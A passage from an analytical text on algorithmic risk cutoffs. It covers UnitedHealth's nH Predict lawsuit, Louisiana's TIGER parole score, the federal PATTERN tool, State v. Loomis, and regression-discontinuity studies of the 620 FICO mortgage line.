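In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known an algorithm would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins allowed the company to add that defence and extended the deadline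 for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October.

The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of the whole class and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins told both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines.

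### What leaked documents can and cannot prove

Leaked documents are good evidence of what a company told its staff to do. The 1% target appears in two internal documents, and NaviHealth's spokesperson explained the figure without disputing that it existed. Before Ross and Herman published it, an outsider with only the company's public statements would have had no reason to suspect that a "guide" had a numerical target.

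The documents can't show how often the target caused patients who still qualified for coverage to lose it. Some case managers may have ignored the target, and some patients would have gone home on the same day anyway. The individual cases don't provide a rate either, because they come from patients whose relatives or lawyers fought the denials and from a handful of former employees, some of them angry with the company, which now has about 2,300 clinicians.

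Much of the other evidence also depends on the same reporting. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the lawsuit cites one of the STAT articles for its claim that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired staff who departed from the forecasts. The complaint therefore doesn't independently confirm what the former employees said. UnitedHealth's statement that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates is more valuable evidence, because the company has the most reason to play down the tool's role.

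To measure the effect of the forecasts, a researcher could compare patients who were equally sick on the same day of their stay but had different forecasts. If those with shorter forecasts lost coverage sooner, the forecasts were affecting decisions. Their later falls, infections and returns to hospital would help show whether the forecasts were also doing harm. The researcher would need each patient's forecast, condition at every review, coverage end date and later health. A large number of denials on the forecast date would not be enough, because NaviHealth schedules its reviews for that date.

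In their July 2026 letter, Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for some of the missing figures, including how many notices it sends to end nursing-home coverage, how long patients have stayed by then, how many appeal and win, and how many of the patients who win soon receive another notice. The answers would replace the 90% and 0.2% figures with real ones, but because they would not include the forecasts, they could not show whether a patient with a forecast of 12 days loses coverage sooner than an equally sick patient with a forecast of 19.

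## Risk levels as a bar to parole: statutes and release records

Under a Louisiana law in effect since August 2024, most prisoners can get parole only if a computerised score rates them a low risk. ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News found that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some of them would not be eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

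### A score built to assign services

The score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 programme to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that it was meant to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would give the most addiction counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend.

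The parole board began using TIGER in 2018 in place of a 13-question form that rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who developed TIGER with Nordyke, says in LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) that almost nobody got out under the old form, including people who posed little or no risk. TIGER put most prisoners on the low-risk side. LSU partly credits TIGER for the fall in the prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to fewer than 27,000 in 2021, but a 2017 law that made more people eligible for parole also contributed.

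For the next six years, the score was one factor among several. Some board members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high rating, so they were already applying a cutoff. Others, such as the former judge Tony Marabella, cared more about prisoners' disciplinary records and accomplishments. Three former members told ProPublica that they did not object to the score as long as the board could weigh it against other evidence.

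A wrong rating does much more harm when it blocks parole than when it assigns services. A prisoner whom TIGER wrongly rates as moderate risk might once have taken a course he didn't need, but now he may spend years longer in prison. The cost-ratio formula therefore gives a different cutoff for each use, even if the forecasts are the same. The new use also needs its own validation under the standards of educational testing.

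### What the law requires

Louisiana's parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, allows parole only if the prisoner "has obtained a low-risk level designation determined by a validated risk assessment instrument". The head of the corrections department must have approved the instrument.

A prisoner needs a low rating to be paroled, but it is not enough. He must also have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and finished any drug treatment he needs. He must have completed 100 hours of pre-release programmes, if his prison offers them, and either completed a literacy, education or job-skills course or earned a high school equivalency certificate. Every member of the parole panel, usually three people, must then vote for release.

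Legislators chose the required risk level, but the statute doesn't give the score at which that level ends. It also doesn't mention TIGER, define "low risk" or specify what the instrument should forecast. Without a vote in the legislature, the department could presumably make thousands of people eligible or ineligible by approving a different instrument or moving the boundary between levels.

The wording predates the 2024 law. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.4* (2017) already required a low-risk level for prisoners who had not become eligible earlier and sought parole at 60 after serving at least ten years. It also required one for prisoners serving life sentences for crimes that were neither violent nor sexual, or for crimes they had committed before they were 18. Most other prisoners could apply after serving a fixed share of their sentence, whatever their risk score.

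For those other prisoners, the score could still change how many votes they needed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which prints the old text alongside the new, shows that parole by majority vote had required a low rating, among other conditions. Leaving aside special rules for certain crimes, the bill made parole harder to get at every risk level.

| Risk level | Votes needed before August 2024 | Votes needed since |
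|---|---|---|
| Low, with the other conditions met | Majority | Unanimous |
| Moderate or high | Unanimous | No parole possible |

A companion law abolished parole for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *La. Stat. tit. 15 § 574.22* (2024) makes exceptions mainly for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The low-risk requirement therefore applies mostly to people who committed their crimes before that date, and it will affect fewer people as they leave prison.

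The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) amended the rules again. It extended the required clean disciplinary record from 12 to 36 months for the groups in the 2017 text. It kept the risk requirement, but allowed parole without a low rating for prisoners facing deportation if they have the approval of the governor and the district attorney and aren't serving time for a sex offence or a serious violent crime.

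### What "80% accurate" leaves out

The main public evidence that TIGER works is LSU's statement that it is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the old form, but LSU does not define "accuracy". LSU bases the claim on 15 years of data on the outcomes of more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. Many risk tools lack such a large sample from the state where they are used.

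If it means an AUC of at least 0.8, that would be a good result, but it wouldn't show how many people TIGER wrongly places above or below the cutoff between low and moderate risk.

If accuracy instead means the share of people classified correctly, the harm that an 80% accurate tool does as a bar to parole depends on which people it misclassifies. LSU reports that 42% of people return to prison within five years of release. At that rate, 420 of every 1,000 people released would return and 580 would not, and the tool would misclassify 200 of the 1,000. At one extreme, all 200 would be people who would have stayed out, so the law would wrongly bar 34% of the 580. At the other extreme, all 200 would be people who would return, so the law would wrongly bar nobody, but the tool would rate 200 of the 420 as low risk. A forecast that nobody would return within five years would be correct for 58%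 of people.

LSU also says that researchers continuously validate the tool, but it describes a validation method only for newer models, still in development in 2021, that would make separate forecasts for men and women. That method is *ten-fold cross-validation*, in which researchers divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested it on every part. This is an internal test, so it can't show whether a model built on past releases works for people who leave prison years later.

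The records cover only people who got out, and officials chose some of them because they seemed safe. Nordyke found that none of the second-degree murderers in the data had returned to prison. But a murderer serving life usually had to persuade someone in authority to release him, so the result may not apply to those still inside. Under the new law, the state will also no longer learn how people with moderate ratings behave on parole.

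### Why past facts can't show rehabilitation

According to ProPublica, most of TIGER's inputs are facts about a prisoner's past, such as his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. None of these facts reflects what he has done in prison to change.

A risk score based only on criminal history can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to reflect rehabilitation. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical histories and 40 of them will reoffend if released. The half who have completed drug treatment and stayed out of trouble have a 25% risk, and the other half have a 55% risk. The model gives all 100 a forecast of 40%, which is correct for the group. If only low-risk prisoners can be paroled and low risk means under 30%, all 100 are barred, including the 50 whose actual risk is 25%. Moving the cutoff can't separate the two halves, because all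 100 have the same score.

Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and similar criminal records, but the board considered their cases under different laws. Allen was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice before. At his hearing in 2021, his warden praised his work on overcoming addiction and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. When a board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong, Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver, and had not violated his parole.

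Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, started drug treatment and taken anger management classes, and he had no recent disciplinary offences. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate rating made him ineligible for parole. He had once violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and TIGER weighs such violations heavily.

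Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong. If 40% of people with a moderate rating reoffend, he may have been among the other 60%. The board might not have released Alexander in any case, but by 2024 it could no longer consider evidence omitted from the score, which it had been allowed to consider in 2021.

A score based on the past has advantages, since staff can calculate it from existing records and a prisoner can't improve it by signing up for courses he doesn't care about. But he also can't improve it by changing his behaviour. The other four conditions for parole still give low-risk prisoners a reason to take courses and follow the rules. The prospect of parole no longer gives that reason to people with moderate and high ratings, whom TIGER's designers most wanted to reach. Alexander told the reporters that prisoners had lost hope and "turned to drugs and violence", though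 his account is not evidence of a general rise in either.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score

Parole in Louisiana has fallen to its lowest level in 20 years. A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News compares the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after. The percentages in the last row are calculated from their figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
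|---|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% | |

The low-risk requirement applies before the hearing, so it reduces the number of hearings but can't directly explain why the board releases a smaller share of the people it hears. If anything, that share should have risen once only low-risk prisoners could appear.

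If the board had held only 714 hearings but still granted parole in 48% of them, it would have paroled about 343 people. The drop in hearings would then account for 515 of the 673 lost paroles, or 77%. But if the approval rate had fallen first, to 26% of 1,785 hearings, the board would have paroled about 463 people, and the drop in hearings would account for only 41% of the loss. Neither split is the single correct one, because the two changes multiply each other. The lower approval rate, which has other causes, accounts for between 23% and 59% of the loss, depending on the calculation.

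One of them is the unanimous vote. If each of three members independently votes yes 60% of the time, a majority will approve 65% of cases, but all three will approve only 22%. Real board members see the same file and tend to agree, so the actual effect is probably smaller. It also applies only to prisoners who previously needed just a majority.

The board's membership also changed. Landry has appointed five of its seven members, and two of those five have voted for parole in only about 21% of cases. The chair, a holdover from the previous governor, has voted for it nearly twice as often. Tyrone Charles, who was 53 and had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20, was denied parole by a single vote. The member who voted no had led the local police department when its detectives investigated the robbery.

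The number of hearings fell for several reasons too. The number of cases the board heard had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says the 2017 law led to the release of many prisoners with easier cases, so fewer people are eligible and a higher proportion of them were convicted of violent or sexual crimes. The 2024 law also tripled the required period of good behaviour, and some prisoners now wait five years instead of two to reapply.

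The most direct evidence of the score's effect is that the board called off at least 70 hearings between 1 August and 13 December 2024, about 16 a month, because of the prisoner's risk rating. The average number of hearings fell from 74 a month in the two years before Landry took office to 30 a month in the two years after, so the known cancellations equal about a third of the drop. That share may understate the score's effect, since it leaves out people who never got a date because of their score. It may also overstate the effect in later months, because the first few months included hearings scheduled under the old rules.

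If the board had approved those 70 cases at the old rate of 48%, it would have paroled about 34 more people in four and a half months. The true number is probably lower because some members had always turned down people with moderate ratings. The low-risk requirement kept some people in prison, but the before-and-after figures mostly reflect the combined effect of several changes. To separate these effects, a researcher would need the risk level, disciplinary record and eligibility date of every prisoner, including those who never had a hearing.

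### The legislators' reasons and the constitutional objection

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, told a committee that the board was receiving so many unrealistic applications that it wasn't giving priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted the system to "run more efficiently and effectively". The falling number of hearings makes a growing backlog unlikely. Even with one, the board could have set priorities without a ban by hearing low-risk prisoners first and everyone else later.

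Landry's main argument was public safety. He described a "revolving door" in which released prisoners keep returning, and blamed programmes that fail to rehabilitate them. His critics point out that, according to the corrections department, 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full terms. This is evidence that the old board, which could release people with moderate ratings, was not choosing badly. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board chose people it expected to do well, and they would probably have reoffended less often with or without supervision.

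The case for keeping moderate-risk prisoners in prison is that they can't commit crimes against the public while they are there. But a year in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000 per person, compared with about $2,200 for a year of parole supervision. Holding someone for five more years therefore costs about $174,000 more on average, though releasing one person saves the state less than that because it still has to run the prison. The prisoner also loses years of freedom. Neither the statute nor LSU's account gives the highest chance of reoffending that still counts as low risk, so outsiders can't work out how legislators or officials weighed the money and the lost years against the crimes they hoped to prevent.

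The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, expects the rollback of parole to double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons, according to *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026). That forecast includes the abolition of parole for new crimes, which will eventually affect far more people than the risk requirement. The prison population rose by about 1,700 in Landry's first two years, which is too little to confirm or refute the forecast.

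The main constitutional objection is that the law violates the US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the penalty for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. Taking that chance away because of a score that good behaviour can't lower therefore appears to lengthen the sentence.

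Louisiana could reply that parole was always at the board's discretion. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court's test is whether a change in parole rules creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has considered a milder change in Texas, which required some prisoners to win votes from two-thirds of the whole parole board instead of a majority of a panel. The court held that applying the rule to crimes committed before the change might violate the ban on ex post facto laws, according to Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*. A rule that removes any chance of parole seems more likely to lengthen imprisonment than one that requires more votes. No court appears to have ruled on Louisiana's low-risk requirement.

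### The federal PATTERN tool

Risk levels also have legal consequences in the federal prison system, but it reassesses prisoners regularly and publishes far more about its tool. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop a risk assessment and to review and validate it every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN, forecasts whether a prisoner will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. It has separate versions for men and women, and for forecasting all crimes and violent crimes.

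Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15, which adds up to about 60 more days over a year of full participation. Under the Act, prisoners at medium or high risk normally have to reach low or minimum risk before they can use their credits. They can ask the warden for an exception, which depends partly on the prisoner's efforts to lower their risk and on whether they would be a danger to society.

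Staff reassess each prisoner seven months after arrival and then every year. His score can fall as he gets older, completes courses or goes longer without breaking the rules. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* found that about 30% of men had moved to a lower risk level for general reoffending by their last assessment, and about 3% had moved to a higher one.

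Those changes help predict reoffending. Among men with the same initial score, each one-point fall was associated with about 6% lower odds of reoffending. By that estimate, a man with a 50% risk whose score then fell by ten points would have a risk of about 36%. This doesn't prove that courses prevent crime, because motivated prisoners may be more likely both to finish courses and to stay out of trouble. But a score that included these changes would be more accurate, whatever explains the link.

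PATTERN's last assessment is only modestly more accurate than its first, however. For men released in 2014 and 2015, the AUC for general reoffending rose from 0.763 to 0.784. A person's past and age account for most of PATTERN's ability to rank prisoners, so Louisiana's reliance on history has some merit as forecasting, but it is harder to defend as the sole basis for refusing someone a hearing.

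PATTERN leaves some prisoners little room to lower their risk level. A man under 26 with the most serious criminal history starts with 75 points from his age and record alone. The deductions for courses, work, education and drug treatment total at most 22 points, which would leave him at 53, a medium risk. He could not reach the low level until he turned 30, when his age would count for 14 fewer points.

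### How federal officials set and moved the cutoffs

Official reviews have repeatedly found that PATTERN ranks prisoners fairly well. In the 2021 review, the AUCs for the latest assessments ranged from 0.75 to 0.79. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covered people released in fiscal year 2019, found a range of 0.745 to 0.776.

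These figures don't show that the mistakes are very different for men and women. The next table covers general reoffending among people released in 2014 and 2015, with medium and high risk levels both counted as above the cutoff.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Share of non-reoffenders above the cutoff | 36% | 11% |
| Share of reoffenders below the cutoff | 21% | 60% |

The tool ranks men and women about equally well, but the cutoffs are much more lenient for women. The reviewers chose the cutoffs to match the earlier version of PATTERN as closely as they could, both in the share of prisoners at each level and in how often those prisoners reoffended. They believed the shares had also determined the cutoffs in that earlier version. The federal line therefore came largely from how many people officials expected at each level, rather than from weighing the harm of holding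 someone who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing someone who would. More lenient cutoffs for women might be reasonable if women's crimes do less harm or if prison harms them more, but the reviewers did not choose the cutoffs for those reasons.

The forecasts of violence are much less reliable as labels. About 70% of the men rated medium or high risk for violence were not rearrested for a violent crime within three years. That share was high because violent rearrests were uncommon, even though this version of the tool ranked people reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.77.

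In April 2022 the attorney general adopted a corrected version of the tool, but its cutoffs for general reoffending differed from those in the 2021 review. These are the ranges for men.

| Risk level | Score in the 2021 review | Score adopted in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | −22 to 5 |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 |
| High | 45 to 109 | 55 to 109 |

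A man with 36 points would have been medium risk under the first set of cutoffs and is low risk under the second, with no change in his record or his forecast. About 43% of men released in the 2017 fiscal year were at minimum or low risk under the first set. Under the second, 52% of men released two years later were at those levels, although their scores were slightly higher on average. The new cutoffs must flag fewer men who would not reoffend and miss more who would.

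The Justice Department says the change reduced PATTERN's racial impact. On the general version, Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners reoffend less often than white prisoners with the same score, so the tool overestimates their risk in comparison. It overestimated the risk for Black women by 6 to 7% and underestimated the risk for Native Americans by 12 to 15%. Officials are exploring whether to forecast new convictions instead of arrests, which might reduce some of these differences.

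Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, raises a similar concern about TIGER. Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people more often, and people from poor areas have had fewer chances to build a work history. Landry's administration did not respond to ProPublica's questions about racial bias. A published comparison like the federal reviewers' would show whether Black prisoners with moderate TIGER ratings reoffend less often than white prisoners with the same rating.

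### Errors in a published tool

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found three wrong point values and a wrong cutoff in the instructions that prison staff were using. Officials had to reassess 1,745 prisoners whose risk level might have been wrong.

The data behind the model had errors too. For example, its developers had counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme, and had given credit for starting courses instead of finishing them. When the reviewers corrected the data and recalculated the weights, 5,130 of 122,891 men, or 4.2%, moved across the line between low and medium risk. Because 2,337 moved up and 2,793 moved down, the total on each side changed by only 456, and an official who checked only the totals would have missed most of these changes.

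Staff also made mistakes when they filled in the forms by hand. For more than 20% of prisoners, the risk level on the form differed from the one a computer calculated from prison records. Mismatches were most common for disciplinary reports and completed programmes, the inputs that let a prisoner show he has changed. This is an argument for using fixed facts, which are easier to record correctly. The federal prison system kept the changeable inputs and automated the scoring in August 2021.

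Outsiders know about these mistakes because the First Step Act required yearly public reviews. Louisiana's parole statute requires a "validated" instrument but doesn't say who must validate it, how often or for what use. If TIGER has a comparable error rate near the line between low and moderate risk, hundreds of prisoners could have the wrong level. They would get no parole hearing, whereas a misclassified federal prisoner might lose some credits until the next assessment.

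### Scores that may inform a sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach from Louisiana's. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high-risk ratings from COMPAS, the commercial tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its method secret, and that a forecast based on groups violated his right to an individual sentence.

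The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score alongside other evidence, for instance when deciding whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community. The judge may not use the score to determine whether the offender goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also include warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

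*Loomis* does not bind Louisiana, and defendants at sentencing have stronger constitutional rights than prisoners seeking parole. Still, a moderate TIGER rating bars parole regardless of the other evidence, and the Wisconsin court ruled out giving a risk score that effect at sentencing. Louisiana's earlier practice was much closer to the Wisconsin rule, because the board could question Allen's score and overrule it.

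That rule is hard to enforce because a judge who gives a score great weight can comply by listing other reasons, and an appeals court can't tell from the list what the sentence would have been without the score. To find out, researchers would have to compare judges' decisions with and without scores, as they have done in pretrial cases.

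## Credit-score cutoffs: natural experiments in lending

Lending cutoffs allow a similar comparison without an experiment. An American borrower with a credit score of 620 is almost exactly as risky as one with a score of 619, but for years many mortgage lenders treated the two differently. If loans to borrowers just above and just below the cutoff turn out differently, the cutoff is the likely reason.

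### What a credit score forecasts

The FICO score, from the Fair Isaac Corporation, is the most widely used American credit score. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a ranking of people by their chance of a negative credit event in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and higher scores indicate lower risk. The formula uses credit history but not income or assets.

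Mortgage lenders use this two-year ranking for loans that can last 30 years. Researchers at Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter when they looked three to five years ahead, though it still ranked borrowers usefully.

A borrower has more than one FICO score. Laufer and Paciorek (2016), in *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability*, point out that the formula has several versions, that lenders can apply it to records from any of three credit bureaus, and that scores change as new information arrives. The same person could have a 618 from one bureau and a 624 from another.

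Lenders may refuse everyone below a minimum credit score, or they may check low scorers more closely, charge them more, or give them a lower credit limit. Mortgage lenders rarely design these rules alone. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), about 87% of American mortgages made from 2018 to 2024 went through one of four automated systems built by the federal government, Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae. Each system either approves an application or refers it to a person for a slower and more expensive review.

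### How regression discontinuity works

A regression discontinuity study measures how much an outcome jumps at a cutoff. If X is the score, c the cutoff and Y an outcome such as default, the jump is:

τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. In practice, researchers fit separate curves to the people above and below the cutoff, then measure the gap between the curves at the cutoff.

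The gap in outcomes is an effect of the cutoff only if average outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly with the score. This assumption can fail if applicants can move their scores just above the cutoff, because those who do may differ from those who don't. Researchers therefore check whether applicants bunch just above the cutoff, and whether traits it can't affect, such as age, also jump there.

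A researcher can use a cutoff to measure the effect of one action, such as approving a credit card, only if the cutoff changes how often the bank takes that action and does not affect the outcome in any other way. Suppose approvals rise from 30% just below the line to 70% just above it, and average debt rises by $400. The cutoff caused 40 in every 100 people to get a card, so the card raised those people's debt by an average of $400/0.4, or $1,000. If the bank also started advertising personal loans to people above the line, the $1,000 would combine the effects of the card and the advertisements, and the researcher could not separate them with this data.

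### How 620 became a line

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are federally sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make new ones. In the mid-1990s both companies advised lenders on how to use FICO scores. Bubb and Kaufman trace the 620 cutoff to this advice in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Fannie Mae had found that people with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of borrowers but accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

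In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of applicants with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one of those below 620. It told lenders to treat a score under 620 as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae refused loans to applicants below 620. Fannie Mae wrote in 1997 that "we do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score", and a 1998 article reported that Freddie Mac had repeatedly told lenders not to view 620 as an absolute threshold.

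The line became firmer when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote it into their software. Their programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, then applied extra rules, including one for borrowers below 620. An applicant with 619 was therefore noticeably more likely to be referred for manual review than a similar applicant with 620. Lenders also used the software for loans they meant to keep or sell to other buyers, so the line spread well beyond the loans that the two companies bought. In 2008 Fannie Mae introduced a minimum score, with exceptions, so a low score, which had been a reason for closer review, became a reason to refuse.

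### More defaults just above the line

Keys and colleagues used the 620 line to test a common explanation of the American mortgage crisis. Before the crisis, lenders sold most of their riskier loans to investors in large bundles, a practice called *securitization*. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower will repay.

Their argument depends on a gap in what investors knew. Investors who bought a bundle of loans could see each borrower's credit score and loan terms, but not what a loan officer might have learned by asking about the borrower's job. If investors preferred scores of 620 or more, a lender could easily sell the loan of a borrower who scored 620 but might have to keep the loan of one who scored 619, so it would check the second borrower more carefully.

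In their April 2008 draft, Keys and colleagues studied more than a million risky ("subprime") home-purchase loans that lenders had made from 2001 to 2006 and then sold. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. The number of these loans jumped by an average of about 110% at a credit score of 620. Loans just above 620 also defaulted about 20% more often than loans just below it, a difference of roughly one percentage point. The gap was 4.4 points for loans made in 2006.

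A higher score should mean slightly fewer defaults, so something other than the borrowers' scores must explain the gap. Interest rates, down payments and neighbourhood incomes were about the same on both sides of the cutoff. For borrowers who had fully documented their finances, the number of loans roughly doubled at a different score, 600, but defaults did not jump there. Keys and colleagues concluded that full documents left less for a careful lender to find out, so carelessness did less damage.

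### The rival explanation

Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders checked borrowers with credit scores above 620 less carefully, but think the lenders were following Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's advice. In their model, a careful review has a fixed cost, so it is worth doing only for applicants who are risky enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $1,000 and catches a quarter of the people who would default, and that each default costs the lender $50,000. The review pays for itself when the chance of default is above 8%, because 0.25 × 8% × $50,000 is $1,000. Of 100 applicants just on the riskier side of that line, eight would default. The review catches two of them, leaving 98 borrowers, of whom six (6.1%) default. Just on the safer side, nobody is reviewed and 8% default. The default rate jumps at the line even though the applicants on both sides are the same, the lender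 keeps every loan it makes, and it has made no mistake.

The two explanations differ on whether the share of loans that lenders sell should jump at a credit score of 620. Keys and colleagues' explanation requires a jump, but they could not check for one because their data contained only sold loans. They showed that the *number* of sold loans jumped, which would also happen if lenders made more loans of every kind above the cutoff.

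Bubb and Kaufman had records of both sold and unsold loans from a database covering more than half of outstanding American mortgages. The next table gives their estimates for 2003 to 2007, in percentage points. Jumbo loans are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

| Loans | Cutoff | Jump in defaults | Jump in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary size | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
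| Jumbo | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo | 660 | +3.2 | No significant jump |

Defaults on ordinary loans jumped at the cutoff without a jump in the share of loans sold. Only jumbo loans at the 620 cutoff fit the theory of Keys and colleagues. For those loans, the share sold rose by just two percentage points, from about 81%, while the number of loans doubled.

Bubb and Kaufman also applied the original method to only the loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans also jumped at 620, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the first study's logic, this would be evidence that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

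Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out the rival explanation using laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which made investors reluctant to buy loans there. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans sold shrank by about 95%. If sales caused the gap in defaults, borrowers above the line should have defaulted more often than those below it before and after the laws, and about equally often during them. Instead, the two groups defaulted about equally often before and after the laws, and borrowers above the line defaulted less often during them. The laws also restricted risky lending directly. Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

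In a later reply, Keys and colleagues argued that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that private investors might. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the ordinary-sized loans in their data had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The two teams also disagree about whether defaults jump at 620 among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, and Bubb and Kaufman could not explain the discrepancy.

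The missing jump in the share sold is strong evidence against using 620 to measure the effect of securitization. Bubb and Kaufman also note that the jump in loan numbers was largest in 2009 and 2010, after private investors had almost stopped buying. This argument is weaker because many lenders had by then begun to refuse applicants below 620 outright, so we can't infer much from the later jump about why lenders had reviewed those applicants more closely before the crisis. Even if Bubb and Kaufman are right about 620, securitization may have made lenders careless at every score, which a comparison of 619 with 620 would miss.

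### A score that no longer predicts smoothly

Under either explanation, the cutoff changed how carefully lenders screened applicants, which changed the risk of default associated with a given score. In Bubb and Kaufman's data on ordinary loans, the default rate was about 23% just below 620 and 26.5% just above it, then fell to about 15% just below 660. If the rate fell steadily in between, borrowers with scores of about 632 defaulted as often as those with scores of 619.

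Lenders hardly charged for the difference. Interest rates were only 0.06 percentage points higher just above 620 than just below it.

People with a score of 619 default less often than people with 625 because of the careful review they receive, so removing it would raise their default rate. An analyst who saw only the repayment records might conclude that they are safer borrowers who no longer need the review. Keys and colleagues compare this problem to Robert Lucas's general warning in economics that a statistical relationship can break down once people start to act on it. A model of default fitted to approved loans reflects both the borrowers and the checks that lenders happened to make.

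### Minimum scores after the crisis

After 2008, people with low credit scores who wanted a mortgage mostly depended on the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures lenders against default. In February 2009 two large lenders, Wells Fargo and Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, announced that they would require a score of at least 620 for FHA loans. In 2010 the agency set its own, lower minimum of 500, or 580 for borrowers with down payments below 10%.

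At the same time, the government announced that it would review the default rate on each lender's FHA loans and bar lenders whose rate was too high. Several lenders responded by raising their minimum credit scores again. Wells Fargo and Bank of America stopped buying FHA loans from other lenders if the borrower's score was below 640. Like NaviHealth's 1% target, the default-rate review gave those applying the cutoff a reason to be stricter than the official rules required.

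Laufer and Paciorek measured how strictly lenders applied these minimums by comparing the number of mortgages within five points below and above each one. In 2005 there were 70 loans just below 620 for every 100 just above it, and in 2010 there were 20. The ratio at 640 fell from about 90 to 45 per 100 by 2012.

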